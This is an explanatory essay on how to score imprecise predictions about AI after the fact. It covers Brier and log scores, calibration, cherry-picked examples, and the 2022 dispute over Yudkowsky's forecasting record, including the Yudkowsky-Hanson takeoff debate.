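# How to score vague predictions about AI after the fact

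## What it takes to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction means grading how well it matched what happened. Weather services do this routinely, as do websites where volunteers forecast elections and wars. The forecaster gives a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and a formula computes a score from that probability and whether it rained. Predictions about artificial intelligence have usually lacked a number, a date and an agreed test. For decades, researchers, executives and essayists have written that machines will soon match people, that some method will fail or that a danger is close. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, observe that public debates about AI rarely produce precise forecasts that events could prove wrong.

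People go back to these old statements mainly because the people who made them are still making claims. A reader who cannot check an argument about AI herself has to decide how much to trust the person making it, and that person's earlier predictions are one of the few things she can inspect. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, examined old predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, for this purpose.

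### The four steps

A scorer has to collect the statements, decide what each one meant, judge what happened, and combine the grades. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes nearly the same procedure for published political forecasts, and most of it also works for predictions about AI.

Collecting predictions starts with a sampling frame, the full set of statements from which the scorer draws, such as one book or everything a person published on AI between two dates. The scorer also needs a rule for what counts as a prediction. Lehner and colleagues used a written protocol that someone else could repeat, and they kept statements that looked hard to judge. Dropping such statements at this stage affects the record before any scoring begins.

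The next step is to work out from the statement which event the author had in mind, by when they expected it, and how confident they were. For this, Lehner and colleagues had several readers write down the probability that the document conveyed to them, setting aside their own opinions.

Different people then judged whether each event had happened. They saw each event on its own, rewritten in the past tense, without the original document or any hint of whether its authors had expected the event or ruled it out. They could answer that they did not know. Judging outcomes is slow even when the predictions are precisely worded. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) hired an expert to establish the outcomes of 100 carefully specified questions, which took an average of 13 minutes each with AI assistance.

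The simplest way to combine the grades is to count the share of predictions that came true. This treats a hesitant guess the same as a flat assertion, so forecasting researchers prefer formulas that account for stated confidence. No formula can correct for an unbalanced set of predictions or a misreading of them.

### What the formulas need

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades running forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions. In his lecture *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that tournament entrants must give an explicit probability, a well-defined outcome and a time frame, which pundits tend to leave out.

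The sentence "AI will soon transform science" lacks a deadline, a defined event, a clear scope and a probability. "Soon" could mean two years or twenty, and without a deadline the prediction could be scored as true but never as false. One reader might say AI had "transformed" science if most biologists used AI tools every week, while another might require major discoveries made with no human help. "Science" might mean every field or a single one, and "will" could express 65% confidence or 99%.

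The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* includes a question on the same theme that can be scored. The question is how likely AI is to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert on the panel that Tetlock and Karger describe gave a 60% probability of this happening by 2040. That forecast has all three inputs, though someone may still have to decide what counts as "substantially assist".

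Making a prediction more precise can leave out part of what the forecaster meant. A person who believes that AI will transform science may well reply that their prediction was never about one mathematical problem. Political forecasters made a similar complaint to Lehner and colleagues, saying that strict clarity would keep them from saying what they meant. One forecast was that Iran would end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme. The phrase has a real meaning, that a government accepts less than it wanted, but after a negotiated settlement each side could claim that the other had backed down.

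Precision is also a matter of degree. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a dispute over the meaning of "regularly sell" and "restaurant" that went to an arbiter. On Metaculus, a forecasting website whose staff and users work hard on wording, about 8% of questions have historically been annulled, according to Bosse and colleagues. Old forecasts made in prose are far harder to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in past forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much of value because the wording was often too loose, the facts needed to check a forecast were sometimes missing, forecasters seldom quantified their confidence, and in most cases he had no baseline for how hard the question had been.

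### The Brier score and the log score

Let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score for that forecast is

(p − y)²

and a record's Brier score is the average over all its forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The formula goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. His version added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the modern figure. Some later work kept his scale, including the tournament that AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* covers, and anyone comparing published scores has to check which version the authors used.

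The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Here higher is better, and the best possible value is 0. A person who gave 0% to something that then happened gets minus infinity. Some authors put a minus sign in front of the score so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) do this in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. They note that the website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

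Both formulas are strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating what she believes. Many natural-looking formulas are not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the right answer. Someone who believes that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 under that rule by saying so, and 0.80 by claiming 5%. Under the log score, saying 17% averages −0.45, which is better than the −0.54 from claiming 5%.

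Suppose two forecasters, one bold and one cautious, predict the same five yes-or-no events. They favour the same side each time, and are right about the first four events and wrong about the fifth. The bold forecaster always puts 95% on the side she favours, and the cautious one always puts 60%.

| Event | Happened? | Bold | Cautious | Brier, bold | Brier, cautious | Log, bold | Log, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
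| 1 | Yes | 95% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| 2 | Yes | 95% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| 3 | No | 5% | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| 4 | Yes | 95% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| 5 | No | 95% | 60% | 0.9025 | 0.36 | −3.00 | −0.92 |
| Average | | | | 0.1825 | 0.20 | −0.64 | −0.59 |

The bold and cautious forecasters each got four out of five predictions right, but the bold one does better on the Brier score and the cautious one does better on the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the scorer has to choose a rule that fits the purpose.

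The two formulas differ most in how heavily they penalize a confident miss. Had the bold forecaster said 99% instead of 95%, her Brier score would have worsened only to 0.196, still better than her rival's, while her log score would have dropped to −0.93, below the −0.69 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. At 100%, she would have tied her rival on the Brier score and received a log score of minus infinity. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases in which overconfidence is less dangerous.

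The log score penalizes overconfidence heavily, which is a reason to use it for sweeping claims about AI, where overconfidence is often what's in dispute. But when a prediction is in prose and readers have to guess the probability, the Brier score is safer because it depends less on their guess. Suppose an author called something "virtually certain" and it didn't happen. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 99% gives a log score of −4.6, and a reader who takes it to mean 99.9% gives −6.9. The two Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998.

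### Calibration and the size of the record

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right. To measure it, a scorer groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's average forecast, p, with the share of its events that happened, o. A common summary is the average of (p − o)², weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. When Brier made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time in the group with stated probabilities of 80 to 100%.

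In the example above, both forecasters were right 80% of the time, counting a 5% forecast as 95% confidence that the event will not happen. The bold one claimed 95% confidence and was overconfident by 15 points, while the cautious one claimed 60% and was underconfident by 20. A third forecaster who made the same predictions with 80% confidence would have been perfectly calibrated on these five events and would have beaten the other two on both scores, with 0.16 and −0.50.

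A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Brier's paper includes an example of ten forecasts in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, that person scores 0.42 and the actual forecaster scores 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the missing quality sharpness, the degree to which forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. They say forecasters should aim to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

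Five events are far too few to learn much about a forecaster. If the fifth event had gone the other way, the bold forecaster would have scored a near-perfect 0.0025 against 0.16. With one more miss among the first four, she would have lost, with 0.36 against 0.24. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes how its author did well on a dozen questions after giving many of them a probability of about 20% when the crowd gave 40%. None of those events happened, which the paper attributes partly to luck. It warns that counting best finishes rewards overconfidence over a short run.

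Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If the events really do happen 70% of the time, the better forecaster's Brier score is lower by only 0.01 on average, while the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It therefore takes about 340 independent questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error, and few people have made even fifty checkable predictions about AI. For scale, Bosse and colleagues ran several AI models on 1,499 questions about late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134, followed by GPT-5 at 0.149, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so a constant answer of 29% would have scored about 0.21.

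The questions also have to be comparable. On sites where users choose which questions to answer, a person can get a low Brier score by choosing easy ones, so *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) adjusts each score for how everyone else did on the same question. An essayist also chooses her own topics, but usually nobody else has made a forecast on the same point to compare with hers.

### True, justified, reliable

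When people argue about someone's record, they often conflate three judgements: that a prediction came true, that the person's confidence was justified at the time, and that the person is reliable now. Each judgement needs different evidence.

We can tell whether a prediction came true from its meaning and from events alone, but to judge whether the confidence was justified, we have to look at the information and arguments available when the person spoke. An online prediction market once gave a 75% probability that the US Supreme Court would strike down the health-care law known as Obamacare. The Court upheld it, and the journalist David Leonhardt called the forecast wrong. A text put online by Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, objects that the forecast left a 25% chance that the law would survive, and that a single probabilistic forecast can't be judged this way.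 It is just as common for a prediction to come true when the confidence behind it was unjustified. For example, a man who is sure that a fair die will land on six is right if it does, but he had no grounds for his certainty.

Calibration over a long record is some evidence that a person's predictions were justified, since it shows whether their confidence was about right overall. For a single prediction, the judge has to examine the reasons behind it, which is possible even before the outcome is known. In one of his examples, Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky may yet prove right but was more confident than his arguments warranted at the time. The weakness of this method is that the verdict depends on the judge's own view of the arguments, and Garfinkel tells readers who find his criticisms unfair to disregard the example.

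Using someone's past record to judge how reliable they are now is itself a prediction. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a tournament run by a US intelligence agency, made this kind of prediction every year. According to AI Impacts, the team picked out the top 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them to work together the following year. It had numerical answers from thousands of volunteers, and it relied on records that were only a year old. Someone who judges an AI researcher's current claims by what the researcher wrote fifteen years ago has only a handful of sentences on different questions, and the researcher may since have changed both opinions and methods.

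## The 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's record and the problem of chosen examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about advanced AI since the 1990s and co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Garfinkel considers him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom the two people most responsible for developing and spreading concern about those dangers. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, usually known as "Death with Dignity", on the discussion site LessWrong. Garfinkel understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI with the wrong goals is virtually certain to kill everyone.

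Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated a low to middle single-digit percent chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI this century. He thought the essay contained few new arguments and had frightened people mainly because they respected its author. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that Yudkowsky had just published hundreds of thousands of words of argument, and that the essay urged people to keep raising the odds of survival. On 19 June 2022 Garfinkel posted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good. He advised readers to give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

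### The six examples

Garfinkel's post supports this advice with six examples. He calls two of them fairly clear-cut:

1. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default.
2. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

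Three more are, in Garfinkel's words, "somewhat disputable":

3. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky confidently expected a small team with little computing power to set off a sudden leap in AI.
4. By the early 2010s he treated the arguments for an AI catastrophe as close to decisive, although Garfinkel thinks they still had large gaps.
5. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which start from theorems about rational choice and draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Garfinkel finds them weak.

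The last concerns how Yudkowsky has dealt with his errors:

6. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Only the first two examples are resolved predictions. Garfinkel says that we don't yet know whether the disputable ones are wrong, and the sixth is a complaint about candour. People could argue about the meaning of even the two clear-cut examples, since the dates in the 2001 passage are given only as a guess.

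### The label and the defence of it

Garfinkel put the words "cherry-picked examples" in the heading above his list. He wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a more positive impression, but he hoped the biased sample was still enough to show a record that was "at least pretty mixed". He had not fully read some of the works he described, and he gave himself about a 50% chance of having to correct something. He conceded in a footnote that picking out bad examples is normally wrong even when the writer admits it, but he made an exception for people who already command great respect and often draw attention to their own successful predictions.

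The exception has some merit. Garfinkel had met people who thought Yudkowsky was virtually the only person able to think clearly about the risk, and someone who believes that can learn a lot from two clearly wrong predictions. One commenter made the more general point that the list's effect should depend on what the reader already believed. Readers who had taken Yudkowsky for a unique genius should perhaps trust him less, while readers who had assumed he was wrong about everything should notice how far back Garfinkel had to go for good examples. Another commenter replied that the age of the examples counts in Yudkowsky's favor only if he had made many checkable predictions since then.

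Everyone else can tell from the label that the true record is better than the list suggests, but not how much better.

### How Garfinkel found the examples

After a long discussion, Garfinkel commented under the original post that not explaining where the examples came from had been a significant oversight. A few years earlier, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list threads to learn the history of the AI-risk community. He came away with the impression that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that each belief had proved false or come to look overconfident.

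He originally planned to present the main belief from each stage, and he used the examples that came to mind first. Then he realized he couldn't show that these had been the main beliefs. He suspected that more thought would bring up favourable examples too, but he didn't want to spend the time on a thorough count. So he dropped any claim that the list was representative and called it cherry-picked.

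By this account Garfinkel did not begin by combing through Yudkowsky's writings for errors, which counts in the list's favour. But striking errors are easier to remember than ordinary successes. The examples that came to mind first had probably also shaped his impression, so they can't serve as an independent test of it. And he doesn't say how much he read, so readers can't work out how frequent the errors were.

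His abandoned plan could have worked as a sampling rule. A compiler has much less freedom when looking for "the belief that guided this person's main project in each five-year period" than when looking for "a prediction that went badly". Someone would have to set the rule before reading and apply it to other people as well.

Garfinkel also said that in a second version he would either defend his conclusion about deference properly, since he now thought the post had left it "importantly under-supported", or offer the examples only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would make it clearer that his complaint about sudden leaps in AI was about how much confidence the arguments of the 2000s could justify. He would add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or leave it out. He still thought the record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions".

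### Could a critic do this to anyone?

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, strongly disliked the post and was confident that he could write a more damaging one about any other central figure in effective altruism. He argued that readers would be treating Yudkowsky unfairly if they thought less of him because of such a list without seeing the equivalent for anyone else. As an example, he listed some opinions he had held as a schoolboy, including that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. He also objected that the clearest examples in the post were old, and he wanted the title to say that the post was a case against Yudkowsky.

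Garfinkel pointed out that his introduction and headings had told readers what kind of list it was. He agreed that people should think about whether a critic could compile a similar list about any public intellectual, but he rejected the comparison with school essays. He argued that very few people in their late teens or early twenties decide for themselves that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organization and spend years working on the problem. He also thought the old prediction about nanotechnology was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one about AI.

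Habryka replied that he had spent a good part of his own teenage years on privacy work because he feared a surveillance state. He added that Garfinkel had not supported the phrase "at each stage of his career", since both strong examples came from the same early stage.

Garfinkel's argument about rarity could work even with a chosen example. Suppose a thorough search would find a failed doomsday prediction in the past of 60% of people prone to dramatic overconfidence and 5% of everyone else. Finding one would then favour overconfidence as the explanation by 12 to 1, even though the critic had gone looking for it. But Garfinkel had no such figures, and he described the type of error after he had seen it. A looser description, such as "a confident youthful belief about technology that proved false", would fit many more people, including Habryka.

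Someone could settle the question by searching the writings of several prominent people for the same number of hours under the same instructions and comparing the results. Neither Garfinkel nor Habryka did this, so the claim that anyone's past would look as bad is also untested.

### The arithmetic of six misses

One commenter compared Garfinkel's method to investigating Alice, a woman everybody considers extremely moral, and publishing a list of as many of her bad deeds as the investigator can find. Nobody had thought Alice was faultless, so if the deeds are milder than people expected, the list should improve their opinion of her. The commenter wanted to know how hard the investigator had looked, how many bad deeds such a search would normally find, and how much good Alice had done.

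Suppose two forecasters have each made 100 statements that we can now judge, all about equally hard. Forecaster A got 80 right and forecaster B got 50 right. A critic who wants to list six misses can do so for either, since A has 20 and B has 50. A reader who saw only one of these lists could not tell which forecaster it came from. The probability that the critic can produce such a list is 1 in both cases, and evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't favour either.

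Now suppose that someone draws six statements at random and all six are misses. On each draw, the chance of a miss is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the chances of six in a row are

A: 0.2⁶ = 0.000064

B: 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.0156

B's figure is larger by a factor of 2.5⁶, or about 244. A reader who first thought the record was equally likely to be A's or B's should now put the odds at about 244 to 1 that it is B's. This calculation treats the draws as independent, which is accurate for a very long record. If we draw six different statements from exactly 100, the odds are about 410 to 1.

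A critic could also read a larger random sample of statements and report only the misses. The table shows what six misses would mean in each case, again assuming independent draws.

| How the critic got six misses | Chance if A | Chance if B | What they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched until six turned up | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Drew 6 statements, all misses | 0.000064 | 0.0156 | B, by 244 to 1 |
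| Drew 12 statements, 6 misses | 0.016 | 0.226 | B, by 15 to 1 |
| Drew 30 statements, 6 misses | 0.179 | 0.00055 | A, by 325 to 1 |

Six misses out of 12 statements suggest the worse forecaster, while six out of 30 strongly suggest the better one. If a critic publishes the misses without saying how many statements they read, readers can't tell which forecaster is more likely.

Readers also have to believe the critic's account of how the examples were chosen. Suppose a reader sees a list of six misses and thinks there is a 1% chance that the critic picked them instead of drawing them at random. A critic who picks would have produced six misses against either forecaster. The chance of seeing the list is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0156, or about 0.0255, if the record is B's, and about 0.0101 if it is A's. The odds drop from 244 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. If the reader allows a 5% chance of picking, they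 drop to 1.3 to 1. A scorer who wants to persuade strangers therefore has to publish the sampling frame and the method of drawing from it, so that someone else can repeat the draw.

Garfinkel's list would be fairly weak evidence even if it were a random sample, which he never claimed it was. It contains two resolved misses, and two misses in two random draws would favour B by 2.5², or about 6 to 1. The second miss also adds little to the first, because both date from about 1999 to 2001 and probably came from the same belief that technology was about to transform the world.

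In a case this clear, even a modest random sample would do better. With 20 statements drawn from each record, A would come out ahead more than 95% of the time. Real forecasters usually differ by less than A and B do, so a scorer would need many more statements to tell them apart.

### Selection by supporters

An admirer can choose examples as easily as a critic. Six hits in six random draws would favour A over B by 1.6⁶, or about 17 to 1. But an admirer who is free to choose can find six hits for A, for B, or for someone who got 90 of 100 statements wrong. Putting the admirer's list next to the critic's may look balanced, but it doesn't help much, because the reader still doesn't know what share of all the statements were hits.

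Shortly before Garfinkel published, a forum user called Jotto complained about this kind of selection. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) objects that Yudkowsky had several times implied that he had a great forecasting record, and compares him to people who say after each fall in the stock market that they had been warning of trouble. Jotto wants anyone who claims credit as a forecaster to use the clear wording and explicit probabilities that Tetlock asks of tournament entrants, to register predictions in advance, and to make enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

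Registering predictions in advance does the most to prevent selection, because it settles which statements count before anyone knows how they will turn out. Yudkowsky's old essays were public and some named years, but nobody had agreed beforehand which sentences were forecasts, so his admirers and critics could both choose examples later. Garfinkel's list of misses therefore falls short of Jotto's standard, as does a boast about hits.

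Two commenters on Garfinkel's post used the same sentence by Yudkowsky for opposite purposes. Writing in 1999, he named 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humans, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. One commenter quoted the sentence as a bad prediction. The other counted the part about AI as a good one, because almost everybody else at the time thought such AI was much further off or not worth discussing. A scorer has to decide in advance whether such a sentence is one prediction or two, because otherwise a partisan can count only the half that supports their side.

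When someone in the discussion asked for Yudkowsky's successes, a defender replied that he had led the effort to take AI risk seriously when hardly anyone else was talking about it. Whatever credit he deserves for being early, this is a single item in a count of hits and misses, and the defender chose it. Another commenter noted that events have not yet clearly proved him right about the risk.

### People who say more leave more to find

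Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought people were giving Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he rejected Garfinkel's method. He argued that if nobody could write a post like Garfinkel's about someone, it is mostly because that person has never made any big claims. He thought anyone who contributes to a new field will have a mixed track record.

A critic can find more embarrassing errors in a longer record even when two people are equally reliable. Suppose that one in a hundred of each person's statements turns out to be embarrassingly wrong. A person who has published 1,000 statements will have about ten such errors, and a critic looking for six will find them about 93% of the time. A person who has published 50 will have six or more only about once in 90,000 cases. A reader who compares the two lists of errors will conclude that the second person has better judgement, when the only difference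 is how much each has written.

The choice of examples also depends on which records survive. Yudkowsky published essays online in his teens, and some are still available, while most people's opinions at that age were never written down or have disappeared. Habryka complained that the criticism was possible only because Yudkowsky had been willing to write his views down. Bensinger supported public discussion of people's records, but he worried that singling out someone unusually candid would teach others to keep unusual opinions to themselves. That would also leave future scorers with less evidence.

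Dividing the number of misses by the number of predictions would correct for how much a forecaster says, but this again requires the full set of statements, which a list of examples doesn't provide. It also rewards safe predictions. If forecaster B, with 50 right out of 100, adds 150 predictions that nobody could doubt and gets them all right, B's share of correct predictions rises to 80%, the same as A's. A scorer therefore also has to correct for how bold the predictions were.

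Ngo described another way in which caution can look like accuracy. Some people report the conclusion they reached themselves, while others first adjust it towards their colleagues' views. Suppose that a researcher's own analysis puts an event at 90%, but she reports 30% out of respect for sceptical colleagues. If the event doesn't happen, her record will look much better than that of someone who also reached 90% and said so. Ngo feared that people would then defer to those who defer to others, and that original thinkers would lose influence through "cherrypicked examples". Garfinkel replied that originality and reliable probabilities are different qualities, so someone can deserve great credit for raising a question and still estimate the answer poorly.

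Ngo thought Yudkowsky probably was overconfident, and he wanted readers to correct for this and then give the corrected view substantial weight. For example, he thought the value of funding an organization to support Yudkowsky's work depended mainly on whether a few key claims were true. He supposed that Yudkowsky gave those claims a 90% probability and that he himself gave them 10%. If readers halve Yudkowsky's figure and give it 30% of the weight, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 0.2. That is only twice Ngo's own figure, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties in such a decision.

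Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought much more was at stake. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. Anyone who adopts that number should value work on preventing catastrophic pandemics 10,000 times less than someone who ignores AI risk, because the work matters only if humanity survives AI, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. For someone like Shah, whose own figure was below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value.

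Shah still saw no point in calculating a Brier score to decide whom to trust, and preferred to ask whether someone's stated beliefs had been reasonable given what others thought at the time. Ngo's approach requires more, because before readers can halve Yudkowsky's probabilities, they need some idea of how often he is right when he is very confident, which they can't get from six chosen examples.

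## Literal and charitable readings of a prediction

Drawing statements at random would address the complaint that the examples were cherry-picked, but two careful graders can still grade the same sentence differently. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, people disagreed about what Yudkowsky had claimed and how sure he had been, but few disputed Garfinkel's quotations.

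### A guess with dates attached

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel counts this as a failed prediction. Habryka replied that it wasn't very confident, because the same paragraph includes the words "only a guess". To him the dates sounded like a range Yudkowsky was 70% sure of rather than 90%. He would dock Yudkowsky some points for saying it today, but he didn't think 2020 was a crazy date to name in 2000, when chips might have improved faster and more talented people might have gone into the field.

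No AI had surpassed humans by 2020, so the choice between these readings affects only the size of the penalty. Reading the prediction as 70% gives a Brier score of 0.49 and a log score of −1.20, while reading it as 90% gives 0.81 and −2.30. Both Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

Garfinkel's heading makes more difference than the word "guess". In it, he describes Yudkowsky as predicting that his team had "a substantial chance" of building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do) before 2010. Someone might well call a 30% chance substantial, and if the event didn't happen, that forecast would get a good Brier score of 0.09. A grader working from the heading could therefore reward a forecast that a grader working from the quotation would mark as a miss. Scorers should grade the original words, not the critic's paraphrase.

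Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's technical designs from this period had held up badly, because he knew of no promising later work that built on them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, interpreted the designs differently. He said Yudkowsky had never claimed that neural networks couldn't work, only that they would be very dangerous and very hard to make safe. Gwern thinks events have not shown Yudkowsky to be wrong. Garfinkel allowed that he might have misunderstood Yudkowsky's view of neural networks. But Yudkowsky had also suggested that his theory might let a very small team build AGI, and Garfinkel saw no sign that the designs were leading to that.

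### The 2008 debate on sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky and Hanson began their debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and met in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected "AI go FOOM", by which he meant that a single AI would improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far smarter than anything else. Hanson also expected very fast growth, but he thought it would spread across a whole economy of AI systems and their owners.

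They disagreed about three ingredients of progress:

- **Insight.** Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the day from superhuman AI. A small team might find them and finish the work in a basement. Hanson thought that large insights were rare and that useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which a big community accumulates.
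- **Computing power.** Yudkowsky's rough estimate was that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe one from 1996. Hanson thought AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".
- **Data.** Hanson thought AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in facts about the world by hand. Yudkowsky thought that the right design could do without most human knowledge, and he called nearly all of Cyc "bogus".

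Garfinkel scored the debate for Hanson because huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to recent progress. He read Yudkowsky as predicting that a little code on a small computer would abruptly raise economic output by more than a dozen orders of magnitude. Garfinkel's main text gives the increase as twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once the AI has nanotechnology. A footnote shows that Hanson had raised this number and Yudkowsky had replied that it "doesn't sound right" except for the last stage. Yudkowsky expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before nanotechnology. Garfinkel argues that the prediction would still be extreme at ten orders of magnitude and with a delay. He's right, but a grader who read only the main text would be scoring a different forecast from the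 one Yudkowsky made.

Gwern was amazed that anyone could think the past decade had vindicated Hanson, whom he remembered as an advocate of many small models, each built by specialists for one problem. Instead, the decade produced simple, general designs that a programmer can write in a few dozen lines and that take over entire fields. Gwern considers this a fair description of what Yudkowsky expected. But his description also includes enormous increases in computing power, which Garfinkel counts against Yudkowsky.

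Habryka called Yudkowsky's position "approximately correct" because he still expected a sudden leap himself. He would have taken many more points off Hanson, and he cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as having said that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano corrected him, explaining that he had said Hanson's predictions about when AI would arrive looked bad, but had then listed ways in which the world looked more like Hanson's predictions, particularly on how gradual and widespread progress would be. Habryka reread Christiano's comment and edited his own.

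Habryka then explained his misreading by saying it seemed to him that anyone who expects AI to take very long must also expect a slow takeoff. As he understood them, Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in weeks or months, Christiano in a few years and Hanson in decades. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's and Hanson's dates were each compatible with either man's takeoff speed, and that neither had been concrete enough in the debate for him to be sure what they expected. To work out Hanson's view, Christiano turned to an essay Hanson wrote in 1998. A scorer would have to decide whether such an essay counts as part of the prediction.

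### Scoring the debate item by item

The 2023 LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* splits the debate into separate questions and asks, for each one, who would have been more surprised by events, someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
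| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Can they easily share better algorithms? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend on great computing power? | No | Largely | Hanson |
| Will AI need much human knowledge? | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Will a few insights be enough? | Yes | No | Depends on the reading |

The author concludes that Hanson did a little better. If the seven questions in the table count equally, he wins between three and five of them, depending on the outcome of the last two.

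Asking about surprise lets a grader score a general outlook that never named an outcome. But the grader has to imagine how surprised the believer would have been, and commenters disagreed about that. The author gave Hanson the question about shared learning partly because people can merge some neural networks by averaging the numbers the networks have learned. Two commenters would have given it to Yudkowsky. One of them pointed out that developers mostly retrain AI systems from scratch, which he thought would be very surprising under Hanson's outlook. If they are right, Hanson gets between two and four of the seven questions, and either man could have won.

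Another commenter thought the author had been too kind to Hanson, arguing that Hanson's belief in hand-entered knowledge implied that neural networks trained with lots of computing power couldn't work. Someone else imagined giving people in 2008 either today's chips or today's research papers, and thought the papers would have taken them a long way even on the hardware of the time. That view favours Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms.

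The verdict on "a few insights" depends on what the phrase means. If it describes the work that goes into better AI, the author favours Hanson, because OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had attributed GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 to a hundred small things. If it means that a simple design will handle many subjects, Yudkowsky looks better. Years later Yudkowsky said he had argued something close to this in the debate, by telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". The author searched the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, which is a claim about its breadth rather than its simplicity.

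In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as strong support for his view. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without human knowledge. His side can cite GPT-4, which is far more general than AlphaGo Zero and learned from a large share of everything people have written.

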